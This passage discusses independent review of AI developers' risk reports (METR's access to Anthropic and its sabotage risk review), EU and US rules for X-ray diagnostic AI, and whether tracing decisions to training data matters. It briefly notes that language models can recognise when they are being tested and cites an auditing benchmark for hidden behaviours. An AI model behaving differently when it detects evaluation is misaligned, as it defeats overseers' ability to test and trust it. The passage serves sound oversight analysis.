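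METR takes no money from AI companies, but its access depends on their policies. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the November work received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules so that a researcher in that position would have to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees.

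Private evidence can also support a conclusion that a developer's published argument does not. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, although the evidence in that report alone would not have persuaded it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. Reviewers who are given private evidence should state which of their conclusions depend on it.

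Since October 2026, a METR team has had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. This access should help METR find evidence that Anthropic did not think to include in a report, although Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

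### What the law requires

In the European Union, software that helps diagnose disease from X-rays is a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence that the software works, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. An outside body has to assess most such software before the manufacturer can sell it.

The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy. The Act sets no general minimum accuracy because the appropriate level depends on the use. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and to take account of where people will use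 the system. Developers must also document where the data came from.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it operates, and companies generally must keep these logs for at least six months. The logs could show which version of the X-ray model produced a warning. The law as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

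In the United States, many AI tools for radiology reach the market after the developer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing device. This does not always require a new clinical trial. A developer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to the model, including how it will test each change, and can then make those changes without a new application. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to.

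These rules mainly concern performance, documentation and monitoring. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to trace an individual diagnosis back to the training images that influenced it.

### Whether tracing is necessary

Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing how they work. They used aspirin for more than 70 years before researchers explained its main effect in 1971, and researchers are still unsure how lithium treats bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that careful evidence of accuracy matters more for medical AI than an explanation of how the system works. If a model has detected collapsed lungs reliably in good trials, a hospital could use it without knowing which training images or internal features were responsible.

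Explanations can also give false reassurance, since attribution methods often disagree. A hospital with limited money might prevent more harm by testing the model on another 3,000 X-rays than by paying for an analysis of its activations.

The comparison with medicines supports a demanding standard of testing. A randomised trial compares how patients fare with and without a drug. Many tests of AI models only measure accuracy on stored images, which does not show whether patients do better when doctors use the model. A pill's composition also stays the same after its trial, whereas a developer may update a model every few months. Drug makers also keep records of ingredients and batches so that they can find the source of contamination and recall the affected pills.

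Tracing is most useful when tests provide little assurance. Testing a model at five hospitals leaves considerable doubt about how well it will work at a sixth, and an auditor could use evidence that the model relies on chest drains to choose which patients to test there. After a failure, tracing can help the developer decide whether to replace the data, change the model or withdraw it. Tracing may also help with language models that can recognise when they are being tested.

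For the X-ray model, the hospital can reasonably rely on a large enough local test, continued monitoring and records showing that the test images were new to the model. It does not need to know which training images shaped each warning. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of patients and conditions from which to draw a test sample, so an auditor has more reason to want tracing. But the results from *AuditBench* suggest a search that finds nothing should increase confidence only modestly.
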